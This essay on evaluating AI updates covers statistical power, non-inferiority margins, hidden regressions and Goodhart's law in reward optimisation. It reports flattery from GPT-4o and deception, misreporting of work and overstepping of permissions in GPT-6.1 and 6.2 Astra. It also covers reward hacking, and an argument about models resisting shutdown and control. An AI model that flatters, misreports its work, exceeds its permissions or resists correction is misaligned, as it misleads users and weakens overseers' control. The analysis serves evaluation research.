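Small updates are also harder to predict than differences between distant models. A model's ARC-AGI-1 score should rise by about five points for each ECI point near the middle of the benchmark's range. The formula's prediction for Gemini 3 Pro was off by about eight points, so a version that gains one ECI point could easily score lower on that benchmark. This fits the results of Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, in which most steps between Gemini versions included a small loss.

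A developer who trains a model specifically for the chosen tests can also make those tests a poorer guide to its other skills. Epoch AI warns that this could make its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) overestimate some models. It gives Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B nearly the same ECI, 114.0 and 113.6, but they scored 54% and 84% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. We can't tell from the ECI whether Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained on similar problems or is really much better at school mathematics.

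A statistical analysis also can't include a skill nobody has tested. If no benchmark measures how well a model comforts people, that skill can't lower the correlations, even if models' scores on it would not track their other scores. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks are probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. Epoch also leaves out rankings in which people choose the better of two answers, a common way of testing work that has no answer key, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

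GPT-5 had a higher ECI than GPT-4.1 (150 versus 136), but Huang and colleagues found that it was worse at withholding advice when appropriate. Someone using the general factor to predict performance would have been right that GPT-5 was better at most technical tasks, but wrong to expect more restraint when it gave emotional support.

Epoch suggests testing the idea with a benchmark that measures something unusual and doesn't appear in the training data, then checking whether the results follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily do this, because they don't know what the models were trained on. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

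A developer knows more about the training data and could choose a few neglected skills at random, have people score the model on them before and after an update, and compare the changes in score with those the general factor predicts. The scores alone are not enough, because a model may be good at both mathematics and comforting people even if the latest update didn't improve both. The developer would also have to repeat the test for new kinds of training, since training on more general text might affect the neglected skills quite differently from training on thousands of extra programming exercises.

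## Telling a real gain from noise and hidden losses

Suppose a developer has chosen the skills, the tasks and the combining rule, and must now decide whether to accept an update. Version A completes 80% of the tasks for one skill and version B completes 78%. B may be worse at the skill, or it may have scored lower by chance on these particular tasks.

### How many tasks it takes

*Sampling error* is the difference between a system's score on a sample of tasks and its score on the whole population. If a system completes a share p of all tasks, its score on n random tasks will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the *standard error*. When p is 80% and n is 400, the standard error is two points, so an unchanged system would score between 76% and 84% on most samples. A two-point fall on 400 tasks is therefore weak evidence that the system got worse.

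A developer can make two kinds of mistake here, by seeing a difference that doesn't exist or by missing one that does. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% *power*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks this takes. If each version attempts its own random sample once, the formula becomes

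n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 78%, n is about 6,500 tasks per version. For a fall to 79% it is about 26,000. With 220 tasks per version, the number behind GDPval's main results, a developer could reliably detect only a fall of about 12 points.

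Testing many skills makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests 100 skills at the 5% level and the update has changed nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, assuming the results are independent. About half the false alarms will look like losses. A developer who rejected every update with a statistically significant loss on any skill would therefore reject about 92% of updates that changed nothing.

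The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each skill then has to pass at the 0.05% level, 3.48 replaces 1.96 in the formula, and the developer needs about 15,500 tasks per skill. That is 3.1 million attempts for the two versions together. Scoring them would take more than 1,500 working years at an hour each, which is roughly what GDPval's experts needed for one judgement. It would usually take less work to test every skill less strictly and then retest those with suspicious results on fresh tasks, since a chance result will rarely recur. But the retest would not catch a real loss that the first round missed.

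### Giving both versions the same tasks

The developer can reduce these numbers considerably by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Suppose the results look like this:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 74% | 6% |
| A fails | 4% | 16% |

A still completes 80% and B 78%, but they disagree on only 10% of the tasks. Two unrelated systems with these scores would disagree on about 33%. Tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference, so their difficulty no longer adds noise. Detecting the two-point fall now takes about 2,000 tasks instead of 6,500, or about 4,700 instead of 15,500 with the Bonferroni correction. Successive versions of one model probably agree more often than unrelated models do, so this method is especially well suited to comparing updates.

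In one of Miller's examples, two models' scores on each question correlate at 0.5. He writes that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but his formula gives a half. With that correction, a developer would need about 730 questions to detect a three-point difference, instead of the 969 he calculates. His advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is therefore a little more cautious than he intended.

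Repeating each task also helps, because it averages out the luck of single attempts. If the system's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, a second attempt cuts the variance by a third. Even an unlimited number of attempts would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

Miller advises against changing a language model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise. Doing so can change the score, and the developer would then be measuring a system that customers won't be using. Suppose a model's chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from one third to 100%, so that it averages 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it gets right exactly the questions on which its chance was above 50%, and its score rises to 75%.

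Large benchmarks can also be less informative than their size suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, so DROP was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

### Luck in training

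All of these calculations treat version B as fixed. But training involves random starting values and a random order of examples, so training B again in the same way would produce a slightly different model. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by training ten small models that differed only in their starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the data. They also tested *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, varied by 1.7 points.

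So B might score a point lower than A because its training stopped at an unlucky moment. This matters a lot to a developer who wants to know whether a new training method is harmful, though not to one who only wants to know which of two finished models to release. Testing the same copy of B on another 10,000 tasks won't show whether the method is harmful, so the developer has to train several copies, or at least look at several checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between late checkpoints also varied a lot between separate training runs, so developers can use checkpoints to estimate the noise with less compute.

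They then divided each benchmark's *signal* by its *noise*. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise is the standard deviation of scores over the last few checkpoints. Both are divided by the average score. If models range from 40 to 50 and late checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. To test whether the ratio was useful, they used small models trained on 25 different collections of text to predict which collections would produce better large models. Signal and noise were each only weakly related to how accurate a benchmark's predictions were, but their ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in accuracy between benchmarks.

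Heineman and colleagues sensibly recommend averaging several checkpoints to reduce noise. They also suggest removing noisy parts of a benchmark, which is riskier for a criterion meant to cover all skills, because a noisy part may be the only test of some skill. A saturated test also has a low signal, but it can still reveal a loss.

### Showing that nothing was lost

Miller imagines two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, with the following results.

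| Test | Galleon's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| School mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, but only Galleon's win in mathematics is statistically significant. Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to reject the idea that Dreadnought is better overall. He is right that Galleon's two losses could be noise. But the programming test has only 164 questions, too few to rule out that Galleon is seven points worse, so the lack of a significant loss there is a weak reason to replace Dreadnought with Galleon.

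A *non-inferiority test* starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably worse than the old one, rather than equal to it as in an ordinary test, until the data show otherwise. Medical researchers use it for treatments that are cheaper or easier to take than the old ones and only need to be nearly as effective. The developer first sets a *margin*, the largest acceptable loss. The new version passes if every value in the confidence interval for the difference between the versions is better than that loss.

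Suppose the margin is two points, and B scores one point lower than A on the same tasks. Their results again differ on 10% of the tasks.

| Number of tasks | 95% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −4.1 to +2.1 | No loss shown | B fails |
| 5,000 | −1.9 to −0.1 | Loss shown | B passes |

With 400 tasks, B looks fine only because the ordinary test is too small to show much. With 5,000, the developer can be fairly sure that B is worse but that the loss is small enough to accept.

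A release rule that requires B to pass on all 100 skills doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. If B has an unacceptable loss on even one skill, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that skill's test, and so at most a 2.5% chance of passing all 100. But good updates will fail. If B is exactly as good as A everywhere and has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing 100 independent tests is about one in five billion. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer needs about 5,800 tasks per skill rather than 2,000.

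The right margin depends on how much the failures matter, which statistics can't determine. Losing two points might be reasonable for writing limericks and terrible for calculating drug doses. The effect of a two-point loss also depends on the starting score. A fall from 80% to 78% means 10% more failures, while a fall from 99% to 97% triples them. People who know the consequences of failure, such as pharmacists for drug doses, should therefore choose the margin. They should do so before seeing the results, because a developer who wants to release B has a reason to prefer a generous margin.

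Losses within the margin can also add up. Ten updates that each lower a skill's score by 1.5 points would each stay within a two-point margin, but together they would take the score from 80% to 65%. The developer can prevent this by comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the current one.

### How training for one skill damages another

The way developers train models makes hidden losses likely. Many of the same parameters contribute to programming and to writing letters, so adjusting them for one can weaken the other. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. It is a particular risk in *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, because training on those examples doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at other things. Mixing in older training material protects the skills that the material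 exercises, but perhaps not the rest.

Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. The model writes several responses, *reward signals* rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Suppose one response to a business plan is blunt and gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for user approval, while another is flattering and gets 7 and 9. If accuracy has 80% of the weight, the blunt response scores higher, 8.2 to 7.4. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering one scores higher, 8 to 7, even though the developer may have changed the weights to improve something else.

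To measure how much a particular kind of training harms other skills, a developer could start with eight copies of one model. Four would get extra training in programming, and the other four would continue with the usual mixture for the same number of steps. If the first group averaged 71 for letters and the second 75, and copies within each group differed by only about a point, the extra training would almost certainly be the cause. Comparing released models can't establish the cause. When the AutoLab tests showed that Qwen 3.6 Plus had lost nearly all its ability to program graphics chips, outsiders couldn't tell whether this was due to forgetting, a change in the data or something else.

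Small regressions can also be hard to tell from noise. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's new models did slightly worse on one group of biology tests and made a small net gain on a harder group. This could be a real tradeoff between two closely related abilities, or it could be noise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users is a well-documented example of a hidden loss, because the company published two accounts of it. Since May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, it often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the combined model.

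The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI later said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged flattery too. In some cases the model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse.

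Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose users accept a model's flattery as long as it stays below 10 on some scale, and each of three changes adds 4. Each change is acceptable on its own, but all three together bring the flattery to 12. Testing every combination would take eight models for three changes and 1,024 for ten, so in practice a developer has to test the final combination very thoroughly.

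OpenAI tested the combination, but it trusted the good benchmark and trial results over some expert testers' unease. Some testers worried more about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it saw that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, published on 2 May, added two other causes, gaps in testing and the way the changes interacted with each other.

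OpenAI then announced several changes to its release process:

- It would add tests for flattery to the process.
- It could block a release over faults such as deception on the strength of testers' impressions alone.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers, who could report problems before the general release.
- Experts' informal testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Announcements of even small updates would include their known limitations.

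A larger trial with the same measurements probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because users can like flattery. A non-inferiority test for flattery might have caught it, but only if somebody had put flattery on the list.

An expert's unease is harder to weigh. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. They will flag 9 bad updates and 18 good ones. Blocking every flagged update would stop nearly all the bad ones, but two thirds of the blocked updates would have been fine. A better response is to ask the testers what bothers them and write a test for it before deciding whether to block the update. This takes days rather than months.

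### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI found the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The decision was about the model's behaviour rather than a lack of skill. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to do more than it had permission to do, without checking back.

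The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* mentions progress on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. The gain and the loss may be connected, since a system that keeps looking for a way past an obstacle is more likely to try one its user hasn't allowed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

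Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain also said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but it doesn't identify them. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how large the losses were or what margin OpenAI applied.

A margin would be useful because the next version had a similar fault. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. In the safety report that Mowshowitz goes through, OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat this as a smaller fault than GPT-6.1's, but it accepted GPT-6.2 only seven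 weeks after rejecting GPT-6.1 partly for how that model reported its work.

### Should conduct count as a skill?

*Conduct* here means what a system does with its skills, such as whether it stays within its instructions and reports its failures. The definition of a skill as something people can do well or badly seems broad enough to include conduct, since an employer comparing two accountants would want to know whether either of them lied.

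Conduct also affects how much the other skills are worth. Suppose A finishes 70 of 100 jobs and reports all 30 failures as failures. B finishes 80 but reports 10 of its 20 failures as successes. A customer can rely on every success A reports, but one in nine of B's reported successes is false, and the customer has to check all 90 to find the false ones. If a finished job adds 1 point and a false report subtracts c points, A scores 70 and B scores 80 − 10c, so B is better only if a false report does less harm than a finished job does good.

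But adding conduct to the list of skills and taking an average would let a system make up for dishonesty with better programming. Giving conduct a fixed weight wouldn't work well either, because bad conduct does more damage in a more capable system. A model that can break into other companies' servers is more dangerous than one that can barely use a computer, even if it exceeds its instructions no more often.

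Conduct also seems easier to change than many skills. One added sentence greatly improved GPT-5's restraint in emotional support, whereas no sentence would teach it to prove a theorem it couldn't prove before. If a criterion merged conduct and skill, a developer might discard a very capable version whose faults were easy to correct.

I think a developer should measure conduct separately from skills and require a minimum score for it, whatever the skills add up to. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a failure is one of conduct or skill. A system that gives a false account of its work may be deceiving the user, or it may have forgotten what it did. The result is the same for the user, but the developer would need to fix a different problem in each case.

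Testing conduct is no easier than testing skill. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the UK's AI Security Institute found, according to Mint, that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both findings could be right, since the institute tested one kind of overstepping, but a developer who had seen only one of them would be misled about the change.

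Serious misconduct may also be too rare to show up in ordinary tests. If a system does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. The developer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In 2025 OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault that affected one user in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people in the first week.

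## What happens when the measure becomes the target

A developer with a general criterion will use it repeatedly to choose between candidate changes, and perhaps as the reward in training. The system then gradually becomes whatever scores well. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One of her examples was an exam grade that no longer separates students once universities expect everyone to reach it.

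A measure does not always fail when it becomes the target, although the familiar wording of Goodhart's law suggests that it does. Whether it fails, and how much damage that does, depends on why the score and the goal differ.

### Four ways a score can stop tracking its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which can affect a broad test of an AI system:

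- *Regressional*: A score is partly luck, so a developer who picks the highest score also picks good luck. The winner will usually do less well on a fresh test.
- *Extremal*: Score and goal go together in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among ordinary answers to medical questions, the longer ones may well be more complete, but a system trained to write as much as possible could produce ten pages that nobody can use.
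- *Causal*: Score and skill share a cause, and the developer raises the score without affecting that cause. People who read a lot tend to know many words and to understand difficult texts. Training a model on word lists will raise its vocabulary score but may not help it understand anything.
- *Adversarial*: Somebody with a different goal acts on the score. A company that wants to top a leaderboard can train on questions like the leaderboard's, even if its customers gain nothing.

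Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid the regressional kind when using an inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical work on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest kind to beat, because one can allow for luck with Bayes' rule. Both are right, because allowing for luck gives the developer a realistic forecast of the gain but doesn't reveal which change was best. *Embedded Agency* considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate, since a system's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

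### The best of 100 changes

Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to a system. Their true gains follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the test adds an independent error with the same variance. The measured gains then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured gain averages about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5 points.

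Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for estimating how much of this is real. When the averages are zero, as here, it is

expected true gain = measured gain × variance of true gains ÷ (variance of true gains + variance of errors).

The two variances are equal, so half of the measured gain is error and the true gain is about 1.8.

The developer has overestimated the gain but still made a good choice. A change picked at random would have gained nothing on average, and with a perfect test the developer would have found one worth 2.5. Testing more changes would increase the true gain further. The best of 10,000 would have a measured gain of 5.4 and a true gain of 2.7. If this were the only mechanism, optimising the score would never make the system worse.

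When a leaderboard becomes a target, comparisons between companies can become unfair. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, the voting website later known as LMArena. According to the summary in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best one. The site also showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave the makers of closed models more data.

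If a company tests 20 equally good variants, and luck typically moves each rating by 10 points, the top-rated one will look about 19 points better than it is. A rival that tests only one variant gets no such advantage on average. In practice the variants do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real, and testing them privately to choose the one people prefer is ordinary product development. Counting only the votes cast after the company has chosen would remove the advantage from luck. But the company with more data would still know better what this website's voters like, which may include flattery.

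### Rare but very large errors

Searching through more changes stops being safe if the test is badly wrong about a few of them. Suppose the test is exactly right about 99% of changes, but the other 1% exploit a flaw in it and appear to improve the system by 20 points when they really make it 2 points worse. If the candidates include any of these, the search will pick one of them.

| Changes tried | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected true gain |
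|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | +1.2 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | −2.0 |

A developer who tries ten changes will probably improve the system, but one who tries 1,000 will almost certainly damage it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how likely very large errors in the score are (the tail of the errors). They call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimising the score too far is useless for the true goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. The table shows a simple case of the strong kind. It would show the weak kind if the exploits left the system's real skills unchanged, because the expected gain would then fall towards zero.

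If the developer checks ten of the 100 changes at random, there is only about a 10% chance of finding a given exploit. Checking the highest-scoring change instead finds an exploit whenever one has won, but only if the developer has a better way to judge that change than the original test. Experienced programmers can review a program's code, but there is no equally reliable check for a new way of comforting the bereaved.

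### Twenty skills out of a hundred

Even a perfectly accurate score can mislead if it leaves skills out. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of effort among 100 skills, and the level of each skill is the square root of the effort it gets, so four times the effort doubles the level. If the developer divides the effort equally, each skill reaches level 1 and the true total is 100. A benchmark that covers 20 of the skills gives a score of 20.

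Now the developer moves all the effort to those 20 skills. Each gets five units and reaches a level of √5, or about 2.24. The benchmark score rises to 45, and the true total falls to 45 because the other 80 skills are at zero. The table also shows the steps in between, starting from a system whose tested skills get no effort.

| Share of effort on the 20 tested skills | Benchmark score | True total |
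|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 89 |
| 20% | 20 | 100 |
| 40% | 28 | 98 |
| 60% | 35 | 91 |
| 80% | 40 | 80 |
| 100% | 45 | 45 |

Optimising the benchmark helps at first, because the tested skills were neglected. Further optimisation does a little harm, then a lot. The last step raises the benchmark score by 5 points and lowers the total score by 35, but a developer who looked only at the benchmark would see steady progress.

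*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about optimising an incomplete measure. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, the same constraint as in the example with 100 skills, where a skill at level s takes s² units of effort. If no level can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with all four at 5. Maximising only revenue and engagement reduces the other two to zero and gives a total of about 14.

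Their theorem says that optimising a fixed, incomplete measure will eventually push the true value below any level one cares to name. It depends on several assumptions:

- People want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another indefinitely.
- The states that are both possible and good enough form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
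- At least one unmeasured attribute can fall low enough.
- The measure stays the same, and the optimisation continues to its limit.

The third assumption fails in the example with 100 skills because no skill can fall below zero, so the true total never drops below 45. The assumption is more plausible for something like the harm done by bad advice, which has no obvious maximum.

The assumption that resources are limited is more doubtful for AI, because developers keep adding computing power and finding better training methods. An untested skill can therefore improve even as its share of the effort shrinks. If a developer spent 500 units of effort, all on the 20 tested skills, the true total would return to 100. That is still less than half of the 224 that would have come from dividing the units equally among all the skills.

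Effort on one skill may also help others. Suppose each untested skill gets a bonus equal to a fixed fraction of the average tested skill's level. Moving all the effort to the tested skills then raises the true total if the fraction is above about 56%. So the harm a narrow benchmark does depends on whether skills share a mechanism, and we can't learn this from correlations between released models.

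### Training against a model of human preferences

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in 2022, using OpenAI's old GPT-3 models. A *reward model* is an AI model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones.

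One of their methods, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. The true score of the chosen answers followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back at zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it with values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, but the true score again rose and then fell.

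Larger reward models, and ones trained on more judgements, gave better results. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. The fall in the true score also shows that independent, bell-shaped errors can't be the whole explanation, since the score would then have kept rising. But the "true" scores in this experiment came from another AI model, so they don't show how quickly human ratings would fall.

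*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to them. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

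Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. The logarithm makes this limit expensive to raise. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, but raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, although a large AI model again stood in for people.

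A reward model can also do well on a fixed test but be poor to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared AI judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests but usually did worse when used to guide training. A developer who checks an AI judge against known answers, as Quinn and colleagues did, therefore still has to test how well it works when a system is optimised against it.

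In an extreme example, *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of its responses that contained an answer in the required format fell from 90% to 11%. The reward favoured responses longer than the model could produce, so the model probably ran out of room before it reached the answer, which had to come last.

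When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56%. The 66% comes from only about 35 answers, so the rise could easily be luck. But a tester who ignored unanswered questions would have concluded that the training had helped. The reward didn't depend on whether answers were correct, so the size of the collapse isn't typical of more careful training.

### The case for a limit on optimisation

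Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The argument has five steps:

1. Training never fully achieves its objective, because models have a limited size, the data are incomplete and training stops before it finds the best solution.
2. The objective never fully captures what the developer wants, because human preferences are vague and depend on context.
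3. Under strong optimisation, this gap can make further progress on the objective harmful, and nobody can tell in advance when that will start.
4. A system that acts independently can achieve most goals better if it keeps running and gains resources. Strong optimisation therefore favours systems that resist human control.
5. Losing control would be irreversible, so developers should stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or limit what the model is able to represent.

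The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that a gap exists, and a small gap can be harmless. The evidence is weaker for the third step, which has to show that the gap becomes dangerous. Maier and colleagues summarise the results of El-Mhamdi and Hoang and a later paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), as showing that optimisation remains useful if very large true gains are more common than very large errors. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

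They still call the harmful case a "plausible default", because a complicated goal leaves many directions in which errors can grow. This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that large errors are common, because we don't know how the errors are distributed. Large errors could also be more common in some skills than in others, since a program that formally checks a proof leaves far less room for error than a judge who scores sympathy.

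A developer who can't predict the turning point may still notice it afterwards and go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Maier and colleagues could reply that this won't work with a system that resists correction. They cite controlled experiments in which AI models tried to avoid being shut down. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the fourth step, a claim about how systems behave when they pursue goals, which Goodhart's law alone doesn't establish.

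It is also unclear where to set the limit. A developer who doesn't know where the turning point is can't know how much safety margin stopping early leaves. A limit might still reduce the risk, but somebody would have to set it by judgement.

### Stopping early and using several measures

The example with 100 skills shows why stopping early can be worthwhile. Raising the tested skills' share of effort from 20% to 40% adds 8 points to the benchmark and lowers the total by only 2 points. But the best time to stop probably differs between skills. More training could still be improving a system's programming after the letters it writes have started to get worse. The developer can save several checkpoints, but each one stops training at the same point for every skill.

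Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. One is to stop the optimiser from changing anything that the measure leaves out. This prevents the harm in their model, but they admit it is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The other is to regularly replace the measure with one that covers whatever now matters most. They prove that this leads to steady improvement if the optimiser wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between updates.

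In their model, however, the person choosing the new measure can see the level of every attribute. A developer who knew the level of every skill would have little need for the benchmark. In practice, developers have to rely on rougher signs, such as user complaints, which can reveal a large loss in an untested skill but probably not a small one.

Averaging several tests reduces the effect of luck on which change wins. In the example with 100 changes, averaging four tests with independent errors would raise the winner's true gain from 1.8 to 2.2. But tests often share errors, as when several AI judges all score long answers too high. If the errors of any two tests correlate at 0.5, averaging four tests would raise the gain only to 2.0, and adding any number of further tests would barely raise it more.

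Using the lowest of several scores protects against exploits better than using the average. An exploit that adds 20 points on one of four tests raises the average by 5 points but can leave the lowest score unchanged. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which this kind of caution and the use of several reward models reduced over-optimisation. However, one faulty test can block a real improvement. For a criterion that covers all human skills, the cost of building several tests per skill is a bigger obstacle, since many skills don't yet have even one good test.

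### Secret and renewed tests

Developers can't concentrate on the tested skills if they don't know which they will be. Suppose testers choose 20 of the 100 skills at random after the developer has finished. The expected benchmark score is then a fifth of the true total. A developer who divided the effort equally can expect a score of 20, while one who put it all into 20 skills can expect 9. Improving every skill equally now gives both the best expected score and the best true total.

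This is probably the most promising remedy, but the testers need good tasks for all 100 skills before they can choose 20 at random. Developers can still neglect any skill that isn't on the list.

Secret tasks also lose some of their value with use. If a developer tests 100 changes on the same secret tasks and keeps the best one, its score will partly reflect luck, even though nobody has seen the tasks. Testers can limit this by reporting only the score of the final candidate, or by using new tasks each time.

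New tasks take little effort when a program can write and score them, but much more when people have to judge the work. Giving two versions 100 new tasks for each of 500 skills produces 100,000 pieces of work. At an hour each, scoring them would take about 50 working years, and the next update would need another round. Testers could cut this to two working years by choosing 20 of the 500 skills each time, but they would miss most losses that affect only one skill.

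Comparing scores on a secret test and a public one can show how far developers have adapted to the public one if the tasks are equally hard, but often they aren't. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro includes code that was not publicly available, but its tasks are also longer and harder, so Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that contamination explains only part of the gap.

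### Can a fixed benchmark show that a system adapts?

Landgrebe and Smith have a more basic objection to benchmarks. A fixed benchmark samples a fixed set of situations, so a high score shows that the system makes few errors in situations of that kind but can't show that it will cope when the situations change. Because human life changes constantly, they conclude that benchmark scores are not evidence of general intelligence.

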